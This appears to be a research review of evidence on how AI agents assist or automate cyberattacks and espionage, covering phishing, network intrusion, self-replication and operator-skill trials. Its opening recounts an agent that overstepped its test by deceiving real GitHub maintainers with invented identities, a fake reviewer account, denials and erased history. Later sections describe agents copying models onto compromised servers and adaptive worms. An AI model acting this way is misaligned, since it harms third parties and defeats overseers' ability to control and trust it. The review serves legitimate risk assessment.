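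Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

That agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It proposed a change containing malicious code. It then researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and emailed them under invented names.

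When another GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. Extracts from AISI's technical report, reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026), show that the model had planned to wait a few minutes before posting this review so that it would not look coordinated. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agent also rewrote its code history to remove the evidence.

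The maintainer refused to approve the change. The user who had become suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly had access to. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

The people running the test did not want anyone deceived, so this was not misuse by a human. But they had not told the agent to avoid social engineering, because they had not thought it necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible by legitimate means. This only partly explains the behaviour, because agents behaved similarly in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not determine how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

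In the phishing trials, researchers designed the deception and the models filled in the details. In this incident, the agent came up with the deception itself, invented the people it needed and changed its story when someone challenged it. This suggests an operator may not need to know much about social engineering. But the agent picked the wrong target, and its story failed once someone examined the code. The models were also not publicly available in the configuration AISI tested, so the incident does not show what an ordinary attacker could have done with them.

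### What a low-skilled attacker gains

The clearest saving is time. Heiding and colleagues first did the work manually for four people, averaging 23 minutes to research each person and 10 minutes to write each email. Their tool did both for about four cents. A beginner also no longer needs to write well or know the target's language.

Some of the skill in these trials was built into the tool. Heiding's team estimated that theirs took 260 hours to build, and they put significant effort into instructions based on established principles of persuasion. Given that development time, they calculated that an attacker would need between about 2,800 and 46,000 targets to break even, depending on how many clicks made money. Ready-made agents have since reduced this work. Lermen and colleagues identified people by giving a summary of an online profile to an existing agent with web search. Symantec's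 earlier test had shown Operator, a commercial product, carrying out a small version of the whole process. But none of these studies measured how well beginners did with an agent.

A beginner also has to get the model to comply, which was often easy in 2024. Heiding and colleagues report that the models never refused to research people, and that simple changes to a request got most of them to write phishing emails. In Kim's study, GPT-4o and Claude accepted some requests only when they had web tools, but Gemini refused to write phishing emails in every setting. These results are too old to show how well current safeguards work.

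Attackers must also get their emails past filters and suspicious recipients. In Heiding's trial, the sender was the most common reason for suspicion. Filters that examine only the text may not help much, since the German university's filter flagged 1 of 3,949 emails in a test. But Czybik and colleagues note that defenders can block a campaign once they spot a pattern, such as repeated sender names. Language models can also screen incoming mail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated all 51 of the AI-written emails from Heiding's trial as suspicious, while GPT-4o caught 15% of them. The test included 18 legitimate emails, too few to estimate the rate of false alarms.

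Espionage makes some of these problems harder. In Heiding's economic model, full automation earned more than automation with a human checking each email, because the checking took more time than it was worth. The researchers say that this does not hold for a single email to an important person, and their model does not cover espionage. The agent researched the wrong person in 4% of cases, which matters less to a criminal with many targets than to a spy after one particular official, and a beginner may not notice the mistake. If the official gives up a password, the attacker still has to use it to get into the network and find something worth taking, which none of the phishing trials tested.

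## How far agents get in test networks

The phishing trials ended when someone clicked a link or typed in a password. To learn what an agent can do after that, researchers build isolated networks with known weaknesses and let agents attack them. Some researchers want to show what an attacker could do, while others automate threat emulation so that defenders can rehearse against a known adversary. Success rates range from almost zero to more than 90%, largely because the set-ups differ. To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know what information and tools the agent started with, which weaknesses the researchers had planted, whether anyone was defending the network, and what counted as success.

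One engineer at Palisade Research built a post-exploitation agent in a week. A person first has to get a USB device into a computer to install the agent, which then explores the network, copies out data and spreads to other machines without human help. It therefore covers lateral movement, collection and exfiltration. The demonstration is hard to interpret because Palisade's summary includes no success rate and doesn't describe the machines' defences or what the agent had to find, so the figures have to come from other experiments.

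### Many models, one framework

Running many models in the same framework is one way to measure what the model contributes. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, did this with 19 models released between June 2024 and December 2025. They built 300 target servers. Each ran one program with a publicly known flaw that lets an outsider take control, plus either one or three programs with no known flaws. The agent received the server's network address, a goal and some common security tools, including a public library of exploits (ready-made programs that take advantage of particular flaws). Nobody defended the servers. An attempt succeeded if the agent gained a working command line on the server within the time and step limits, typically 40 minutes and 40 steps.

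Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, breaking into 69.3% of the servers with one extra program and 68.7% of those with three. The weakest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from September 2024, broke into 12.0% and 10.7%. All the models had the same tools and instructions, so these differences come mainly from the models themselves. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a broad test of reasoning, coding and other skills, also tended to succeed more often. Across the 14 models with a LiveBench score, the correlation was *r* = 0.89 on the servers with one extra program, which means the scores account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in success. Improving a model's general ability may therefore make it better at hacking, even if its developer doesn't intend that.

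The top score is less impressive than it looks. Luo and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each server and counted the server as broken into if any attempt succeeded, so Gemini's success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 23% (one success on each server it broke into) to 69% (three successes on each). The 300 servers also contain only 30 different flaws, each repeated on ten servers, so a model that could reliably exploit 21 of the flaws and none of the others would score 70%.

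Much of the specialist knowledge came from the tools. Gemini exploited one flaw that became public in April 2025, although its training data ended in January, because the library contained an exploit for it. The model had to recognise the software on the server, find the right exploit and set it up correctly. Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of the failures to the tools, for instance because the library had no suitable exploit, and 42% to the model's misuse of them. Better tools would probably have raised every model's score.

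Some successes may also come from memorized solutions. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of agents attacking public practice machines, warns that published solutions may well be in the training data, so a solved machine does not prove that the agent reasoned its way in. The flaws Luo and colleagues used are public too, and some date from 2015. Possible memorization makes it harder to predict how an agent would cope with an unfamiliar flaw, but it matters less to an attacker whose targets have left old flaws unrepaired, since a memorized solution works on those as well as a new one.

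### What improved between 6% and 81%

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of the same models on a longer task. The agent had to break into a server, find login details, copy a language model and its agent framework onto it, and get the copy running. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The samples are small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

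The term "self-replication" fits the Claude results only loosely. Claude has no access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model that the researchers supplied. Air and colleagues recorded how many runs got through each stage:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Copied the model's files | Started the copy | Copy answered requests |
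|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

All three versions took control of the server almost every time. The improvement was in the next steps, moving about 119 gigabytes of files and installing the software to run them. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the files. Opus 4.5 usually copied them but then could not get the model to respond.

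The rise from 6% to 81% therefore mainly measures how well Claude completes a long technical job on a machine it already controls. It is almost no evidence of whether Claude became better at breaking in, because the break-in was too easy to reveal differences between the models. Each target was a web application with one simple flaw and no defences such as a firewall or intrusion detection. The login details for the whole server were stored where the application could read them, which Air and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice. They also told the agent which server to attack.

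The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. This makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused 4 times in 40, but more for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which refused 46 times in 82. GPT-5.4's success rate is 33% when refusals are left out and 15% when they are counted as failures. The higher figure is a better measure of the model's ability, but the lower one is closer to what a person would have got from a single request.

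Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre processor, also reached 33%, and it did copy itself. In one demonstration it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human input after the first instruction. The researchers had prepared a vulnerable application on each of the three targets. In repeated trials with a larger Qwen model, 19% of runs produced a working copy on the first target. Only 9% of runs from a copied system produced a working copy on a second target, and 6% on a third.

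Palisade also published a simulator in which Opus makes 13,000 copies of itself in twelve hours, equivalent to doubling about every 53 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets and that the researchers call its result an upper limit. Real growth would slow once the agents had trouble finding vulnerable servers with enough computing power. Air and colleagues did not test this search, which they think is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

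A spy usually needs to get from the first compromised computer to the one that holds the information. In the experiments that test this, the framework matters far more than the model. Most espionage doesn't need a huge model on the victim's server, where it would be easy to notice.

### One model, two frameworks

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 computers for *Incalmo*, some modelled on real breaches. One imitates the 2017 attack on the credit agency Equifax. The attackers entered through a known flaw in two web servers, found unprotected passwords on one of them, and used those passwords to take data from 48 databases. Each agent started with no map of the network and had to combine known weaknesses in a similar way. It succeeded if it obtained at least one important asset, such as the data in one database.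 None of the three measures of success covered whether a defender would have noticed the attack.

The researchers first tried existing systems, in which the model writes its own commands. The best of these, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions that an expert at a leading AI company had helped write, succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. The same model succeeded in 37 when run in the researchers' own framework, Incalmo. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

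In Incalmo, the model decides what to do next, such as scanning part of the network or infecting a certain server, and specialised programs carry out the decision. Other software tracks what the agent has discovered and which machines it controls. Singer and colleagues designed it this way after studying why the earlier systems failed. The models had pursued irrelevant tasks, made mistakes in their commands and lost their place as the record of the session grew. Depending on the model, the system with expert instructions had correctly carried out only 1% to 30% of the steps the attack required.

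Incalmo also worked with weaker models. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small, cheap model from 2024, succeeded in most of the networks, and Singer and colleagues concluded that their framework mattered more than the size of the model. The results are good evidence that models of that period could choose sensible steps, but not that they could carry them out, because the researchers had written the programs that did so. Good tools alone were not enough, though, since Caldera, an established emulation platform with more than 1,000 ready-made actions and no language model, also largely failed on the ten networks where the researchers tested it.

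Guan, Blanchard and colleagues used an even more elaborate framework in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that copies itself between machines. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so repairing a few flaws stops them. This one uses a language model to devise an attack for each machine it targets. The researchers released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, each with at least one common weakness. It started on one compromised computer with no information about the others, and could initially use a model running on computers outside the network. The machines had no endpoint detection or active defence software, and nobody responded to the attack.

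Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days. On average, the worm gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 out of 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified. Even 70% is a high rate for a week without human help, but it depends on every machine being vulnerable. Guan and colleagues point out that a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, and they did not test whether the worm could tell them apart.

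The worm also spread slowly, reaching about three new machines a day, while the 2017 WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a worm confined to 33 machines soon runs out of new ones to infect.

The model behind the worm runs on a single graphics processor, and earlier researchers had judged models of that size too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues argue that such models make good enough decisions but lack specialist knowledge. Their framework compensates by dividing the attack into stages, checking each stage's result before starting the next, and giving the model reference material when it becomes relevant. Using public security notices, the worm exploited three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. A simpler design that gave the model one general instruction and a set of tools "fails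 rapidly", according to the paper. Someone who downloaded the same model would therefore still have much work to do to reproduce the worm, particularly because the researchers have withheld key parts of the framework.

More recent models seem to need less of this support. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tested ordinary coding agents, the kind programmers use at work, on the 104 hacking tasks in the XBOW benchmark. They compared the scores with published results from specialised hacking frameworks, using the closest models available. The specialised frameworks did somewhat better in some comparisons, but the ordinary agents solved a large share of the tasks. The number of tasks an ordinary agent solved at least once over several runs could match or exceed some of the published results. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the same coding agent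 raised its scores substantially.

This does not contradict the Incalmo results, because the XBOW tasks are separate challenges, and an agent attacking a network of 50 computers has much more to keep track of. But the difference between 3 networks without a special framework and 37 with one applies to a model from May 2025. A current model might do much better than 3 without the framework.

### From threat report to rehearsal

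Threat emulation starts with a published account of what a group of attackers did. Traditionally, a specialist reads the report, identifies the techniques, works out how to reproduce them safely and tests each one. This is slow work, and MITRE's evaluation programme published only 14 emulation scenarios between 2019 and 2025.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, automated most of this process with language models. In outline, it works as follows:

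1. The model reads the report and lists the attackers' goals, leaving out details that apply only to the original victim. It labels each goal with an ATT&CK tactic.
2. Using a description of the test network, the model turns each goal into one or more steps. It assigns an ATT&CK technique to each step and notes which steps depend on others.
3. Caldera runs the steps in order on the isolated network and records which ones fail.
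4. Software sorts the failures by type, and the model tries to repair them, up to three times.
5. The researchers compare the techniques in the finished sequence with those in the original report.

The researchers tested the system on 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency, averaging 41.5 pages each. The network was three Windows computers cut off from the internet, with nobody defending them. The researchers switched off the antivirus software, set up whatever each attack required and wrote the description of the network, including account details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the best overall results. Its sequences averaged 27.3 steps, of which 69.63% ran on the first attempt and 84.22% after repairs. Preparing a sequence took about three minutes and cost $0.35 in model fees.

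A step can run without faithfully imitating what a report describes. On average, the sequences included only 52.48% of the techniques in the reports. Of the techniques in the sequences, 73.95% came from the reports, and the model added the rest. The model had merged some of the missing techniques into other steps. But its instructions also allowed it to insert a harmless placeholder where a real action was impossible, so a step could run without testing anything. A model can also have a higher success rate for individual steps because it attempts less. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 87.86%, but its sequences were only half as long and matched the reports least well.

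All 11 sequences reached the attackers' final goal, which in most cases was to copy data out. Choi and colleagues consider this notable because the computers passed 91% of the checks on an official security checklist. However, the failures included missing security updates, disabled firewalls on two computers and no antivirus software on the third, all of which would matter in a real attack. Five of the 11 scenarios used only one of the computers, so they involved no lateral movement.

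The framework's repairs raised the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points for each of the four models tested. The gain was larger on ten shorter reports in a different test environment, where repairs raised the share of steps that ran from 32.90% to 65.17%. AURORA, an earlier system that also uses a language model, achieved 60.72% on the same reports without any repairs. The framework, in which a model writes and corrects its own commands, was thus only slightly more successful than AURORA, which chose from a library of 5,555 actions already known to work.

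Automated emulation is also possible without a language model. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2026) describes a planner with a library of attack actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can start and effects that follow if it succeeds. For example, the planner can copy a file out of the network only if it has found the file and has permission to read it. The user chooses a goal, and the planner selects, partly at random, from the actions whose effects bring it closer to that goal. It updates its plan as it gathers information about the network.

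The planner was tested on whether it could reach such goals in a simulated company network with no advance information about it. Given suitable actions, it took over an entire Windows domain, a group of centrally managed computers. Users can adjust how stealthy the imitated attacker is, vary its route to give trainees a new problem, or repeat an attack exactly to compare two security products. Exact repetition is harder with a language model, which may choose differently each time. But the planner can only use the actions in its library, so people have to supply all the technical expertise in advance.

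### What an expert's plan adds

An expert can also help an agent by telling it what to do. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the Canadian AI Safety Institute by varying how much of the plan came from a person. The agents worked in an isolated Windows network, where they already controlled one computer and had to reach a protected file on another. The researchers had left weaknesses that lateral movement depends on, such as recoverable administrator login details. The first scenario involved a single chain of moves, and the second was longer and more complicated. The network had some protective software, which the agents were free to disable, but no human defenders. The researchers did not test whether normal monitoring would detect the agents and left that to future work.

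With an expert's plan, the agent received a fixed list of nine or ten steps and a way to check each one. When it made its own plan, it divided the objective into steps. In the fully autonomous mode, it received only the objective and basic information about its starting point, and had to survey the network before deciding what to do. A second copy of the same model judged whether each step had succeeded. The researchers checked these judgements by hand for the runs with an expert's plan.

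The table shows how many steps each model completed in its best run:

| Model | Scenario 1: expert's plan | Own plan | Fully autonomous | Scenario 2: expert's plan | Own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
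| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | – | – | – | – |

When given an expert's plan, three of the five models completed the first scenario. None completed the second, and the best attempt got through six of its ten steps. These results are the best of several runs, so a typical run would have gone worse.

The other columns are harder to compare because each model wrote its own list of steps, which could be as small as the model made them. A high score did not always mean that the agent got the file. In the first scenario, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 steps in the fully autonomous mode, but one of the four it missed was gaining access to the target. Opus 4.5, working from its own plan, failed to obtain the administrator's login details but found another way to the file. The two scores differ by only three steps,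 but for a spy the Sonnet run would be a failure and the Opus run a complete success.

The expert's plan most clearly improved efficiency. With it, Sonnet 4.5 completed the first scenario in 17 minutes. In the fully autonomous mode, the model worked for 199 minutes, used almost ten times as much text and did not reach the file. A plan written by the model itself was not a reliable substitute. In both scenarios, Opus 4.5 did better with its own plan, but Sonnet 4.5 completed a larger share of its steps in the fully autonomous mode.

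Mamun and colleagues compare the agents to "junior cyber operators following explicit instructions". Many runs stalled when an agent repeated a failed action with only superficial changes. In others, the agent carried on as though it had obtained a password when it had not. One agent spent 29 minutes looking for login details, found none, then tried an old password on a new machine, which failed. An experienced operator would probably have spotted these mistakes quickly.

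This somewhat supports the view that agents multiply skill, since the same models did much better with an expert's help. But the expert's plan specified what to do at each step, so the experiment does not show how much a vaguer plan from a less knowledgeable person would have helped. The researchers concluded that the agents often struggled mainly with carrying out and checking the steps, and less with thinking of a plan. Singer and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier models, and Incalmo overcame it by giving the execution to other software.

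If execution is the main weakness, specialised frameworks and expert plans should matter less as models become more reliable at long technical jobs. The self-replication test is evidence that this is happening. All three versions of Claude ran in the same basic framework, with a single general-purpose tool and no specialised help. Opus 4 took over every server but nearly always failed at the work that followed, while nine months later Opus 4.6 usually finished it.

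## How much skill the operator still needs

In the test-network experiments, researchers varied the model, the framework or the plan, but they ran the agents themselves and knew what the networks contained. To find out what a less knowledgeable operator could do, researchers have to ask people of different skill levels to attempt the same attack, with and without AI.

### What uplift measures

For an attack that either succeeds or fails, researchers can calculate uplift as the difference between two rates:

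uplift = completion rate with AI − completion rate without AI

If 30 out of 100 people complete an attack with AI and 10 out of 100 complete it without AI, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more motivated or more skilled than those who don't.

Operator skill raises three separate questions: whether AI helps a novice, whether it helps an expert more, and whether an agent can do the task with almost no human contribution. Suppose an agent completed an attack 80% of the time regardless of the operator's skill. A novice who would succeed 5% of the time alone would gain 75 percentage points, and an expert who would succeed 50% of the time alone would gain 30. But novices can also gain more than experts and still fail most of the time. The completion rate novices reach with AI is therefore better evidence of how much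 skill the operator still needs than the size of their gain.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK's AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial of how much AI helps people with hacking. The trial took place between September 2025 and January 2026 and had 157 participants, according to *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, some in cybersecurity. Half had no access to AI. The other half could use chatbots running OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

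The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked questions that led to a complete attack. Together, the chains covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated gains from AI in completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant at any skill level, so chance could plausibly explain them.

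A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. If the participants had split evenly between novices and technical people, each of the four groups would have had about 39 members. If 20% of the novices had then finished without AI and 38% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains combines the uncertainty in both estimates. With about half the technical participants finishing, the margin of error for that difference would be around 30 points either way. The trial is therefore compatible with AI having made no difference on the easiest chain or having helped novices a great deal.

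The harder chains provide less information about uplift because almost nobody finished them, so the two groups' completion rates would be close even if AI got people much further along. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue but did not improve their performance equally at every step.

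Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not statistically significant, and they exclude everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

Safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

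### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026 RAND published a re-test of the same challenges, this time with no recruited participants. Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the model fees totaled less than $20. Apart from giving it simple instructions, the researchers intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

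Participants in the original trial had eight hours, and almost none of the novices finished the harder chains without the agent. If novices could get the same results from the agent as RAND's researchers did, their completion rate on those chains could rise by nearly 100 percentage points.

But the re-test was not a second randomised trial and did not measure novices' uplift. The researchers already knew that the challenges had solutions, whereas a novice might give up when the agent stalled or believe a false report of success. Solving each challenge also doesn't establish a success rate. In one run, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning about systems not fully cleaned up after an intrusion, but it also makes that run a poor measure of what the model could do alone.

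RAND used newer models in the re-test and also replaced the chatbot with an agent, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Other evidence gives some idea of each effect.

AISI tracks models' progress with "time horizons", the length of task a model can complete by itself, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the time horizon for hacking tasks at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Opus 4.6 came about six months after the best models in the trial. At AISI's rate, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in that time. AISI cautions that time horizons are "inexact predictors of performance", because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

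### Chatbots and agents with the same models

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour student capture-the-flag competition with 17 new challenges. The participants could consult a chat assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. The researchers also gave the challenges to autonomous agents running those three models, which allows a comparison between people using the assistant and the agents.

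The best agent, a commercial product running Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 out of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, for less than $100. That would have put it second among the human teams. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600, enough for third. The choice of model also affected the score, since the commercial agent got only 1,100 points with Haiku 3.5.

The chat records help explain why the agents did so well. Participants often gave the assistant a whole challenge with little other information, then ran whatever commands it suggested. They reported the result a median of 23 seconds after each suggestion and rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. In effect, many were passing messages between the model and the computer, which an agent does for itself. On hard challenges, novices also gave the assistant too little context and then kept pursuing an approach that could not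 work.

Tang and colleagues conclude that knowing how to use AI can partly make up for not knowing how to hack. Among participants with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 91% solved more than one challenge. However, the study measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, so these participants were not true beginners. The study also had no group working without AI, so it cannot estimate how much AI helped.

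### One student and a thousand teams

Two other studies do compare people who had AI agents with people who did not, but neither assigned the agents at random.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a study from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, followed one novice for almost a year as she used an agent framework. The novice, who was one of the paper's two authors, was a computer science student with about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems. She had taken one university course in cybersecurity but had never tried hacking. After practising on other challenges, she attempted five from the previous year's national competition. The study compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried challenges from the same competition.

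She solved four of the five challenges, including the one rated hardest, which only two of the four respondents who reported trying it had solved. But she was often slow. One beginner challenge took her seven hours, while the respondents averaged 1.8. It took her that long partly because the framework could not use a debugging tool properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She gave up on the fifth challenge after ten hours and about twenty attempts.

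The results suggest that someone with a general IT background could use an agent to get started in hacking, even with the older models in this study, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. Someone without that background might have got stuck at the manual calculation. The study cannot separate the agent's contribution from what she already knew or learned during the year. The comparison group is also weak, because its members volunteered and reported their own times, and only 4 to 18 of them provided data on each challenge.

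Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, has data on many more people. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams in a 72-hour contest in November 2025. Eighty-seven of the AI teams (72.5%) solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 441 of the human-only teams (46%).

The gap of 26.5 percentage points between the AI teams and the human-only teams could reflect effort and prior skill as well as AI, because teams chose whether to enter with an agent. Some AI teams used specialised products, and the commercial agent that Tang and colleagues tested had been among the top performers in this contest. The human-only group includes any team that attempted at least one challenge, so some may have left after a few minutes.

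Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had a "3.2x higher solve rate". But among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7. The company got 3.2 by averaging the ratios for each challenge, which gives great weight to challenges that few teams solved. For example, if AI teams beat human teams by 50% to 40% on one challenge and by 4% to 0.5% on another, the ratios are 1.25 and 8. Their average is about 4.6, even though the AI teams' overall solve rate is only a third higher.

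Hack The Box also found that AI teams' advantage in solve rate shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams, while their advantage in speed grew to about four times. It reported that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. These results are weak evidence about novices and experts because the company sorted teams by their final ranking and did not measure their skill beforehand. A low-ranked team might have consisted of experts who played for an hour. The top 5% of the AI group was also only six teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team.

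The company recommends that employers train staff to supervise AI, and it sells that training. Some of its labels are also misleading, such as "early career" for results that cover teams of every level.

### What expertise still adds

Better-controlled evidence that AI narrows the skill gap comes from a more limited task, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, one with a language model and one without. The researchers chose at random which program came with the model, then scored each person's explanations and divided each score by the time taken.

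With the model, novices' average rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of 98% before rounding, and was no longer detectably different from the experts' average. Experts gained very little. The size of the novices' gain is uncertain because the paper also gives their average without the model as 0.06, which would make the increase only about 17%. The novices already had two years' experience on average.

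The model helped least with finding vulnerabilities, the part of the work closest to an attack. Participants who more often asked it to look for vulnerabilities tended to understand the programs less well, and three of them reported a nonexistent flaw because the model had suggested it. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better at finding flaws. A follow-up from October, *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), compares autonomous agents with the same human data, so it concerns what agents can do alone rather than how much they help people.

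In the student competition, experts could still improve on the best agent. Tang and colleagues asked its developers to return to the five challenges it had failed and step in where they thought it would help. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough to have won the competition. In one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a display on a machine without one. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to study the code instead. This advice took little effort to give, but a beginner might not have known there was another approach.

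*AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark published in June 2026, gave agents different amounts of help on the same tasks, which indicates what kinds of knowledge they lack. GPT-5.5 broke into web applications in 19% of single attempts without hints and 36% when it knew which pages were vulnerable. For attacks that continued inside a network, a map of the network did not raise the average success rate across the agents tested, but hints about specific vulnerabilities raised it by about 13 percentage points. An expert might be able to provide such hints from experience, but a novice would have to rely on the agent to find the vulnerabilities.

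Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described findings in May from early users testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable hacking models in real-world environments. The findings suggested that even these models might still need significant human expertise to work effectively, particularly to direct them and check their results. Defenders may need this expertise more than attackers do, because a company has to check every reported flaw before deciding what to fix, while an attacker can ignore the false reports after finding one flaw that works.

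### Where the skill floor has fallen

The skill an operator needs has fallen most clearly for self-contained technical tasks with a definite answer, such as exploiting a known weakness on an undefended system. For these tasks, an operator using an agent from spring 2026 needs to be able to install it, describe the goal and notice when it has stopped working. Some evidence of this also comes from outside the laboratory. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a beginner who breached 14 companies. Understanding an unfamiliar program probably also takes less experience than it used to, though how much less is unclear.

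Agents can now do more without help. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the cyber ranges AISI was then using. AISI built a harder one, and in December *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten it. These results make it more likely that a novice could complete a long attack, but they do not measure what novices achieve. There appears to be no published randomised trial of novices using agents with models from the second half of 2026.

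Novices may also struggle to use the newest models for attacks. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), last updated in late October, found that every leading US provider it tested restricted autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. Even if a model could carry out a whole operation, it would be of little use to a novice who could not get past these controls. For people who depend on these providers, safeguards can therefore raise the skill needed above what the models' abilities alone would suggest.

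The minimum skill needed for much of espionage remains unmeasured. None of these trials tested whether a novice with an agent could choose a worthwhile target, recognise the few valuable documents among thousands, or keep access to a network for months without being noticed. Capture-the-flag challenges are a poor test of this because participants know what to look for and get confirmation when they find it. A better trial would have novices and experts, with and without an agent, pursue a broad intelligence goal on a realistic network, and have specialists judge the value of what they brought back.

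## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

In September 2025, attackers whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a real espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The campaign involved choosing targets and deciding what was worth stealing, which the trials of operator skill left out. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, roughly the hands-on steps of the attacks.

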